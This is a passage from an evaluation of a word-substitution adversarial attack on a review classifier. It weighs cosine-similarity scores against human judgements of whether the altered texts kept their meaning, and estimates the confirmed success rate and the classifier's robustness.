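| Average cosine after three random replacements | 0.97 (standard deviation 0.01) |
| Typical change in the victim model's embedding | Cosine 0.98, norm ratio 0.80, relative size 0.27 |

Judged by cosine similarity alone, this attack is powerful and preserves meaning. The altered reviews have cosine scores 3.5 standard deviations above those of unrelated reviews and higher than those of true paraphrases, and the classifier gets 62% of the altered reviews wrong.

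The other results contradict this. Three random replacements also give a cosine of 0.97, so the high score comes mostly from the 37 unchanged words. Human readers found that only a quarter of the successful texts kept their meaning, which reduces the confirmed success rate to about 16% (62% × 0.25). With only 200 rated texts, the plausible range is roughly 12% to 19%.

The attack does exploit the classifier, since random replacements rarely change its answer. The cosine of 0.98 in the victim model's embedding space implies that the embedding moved by at least 20% of its norm. It actually moved by 27%, more from shortening than from a change in direction. The researchers should therefore test whether the classifier relies on the embedding's length.

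The classifier keeps 38% of its correct answers if every changed answer counts as an error, and about 84% if a changed answer counts only when the altered text kept its meaning. The second figure is an upper bound because the attack stops at its first success and may have missed another alteration that keeps the meaning and also changes the answer.
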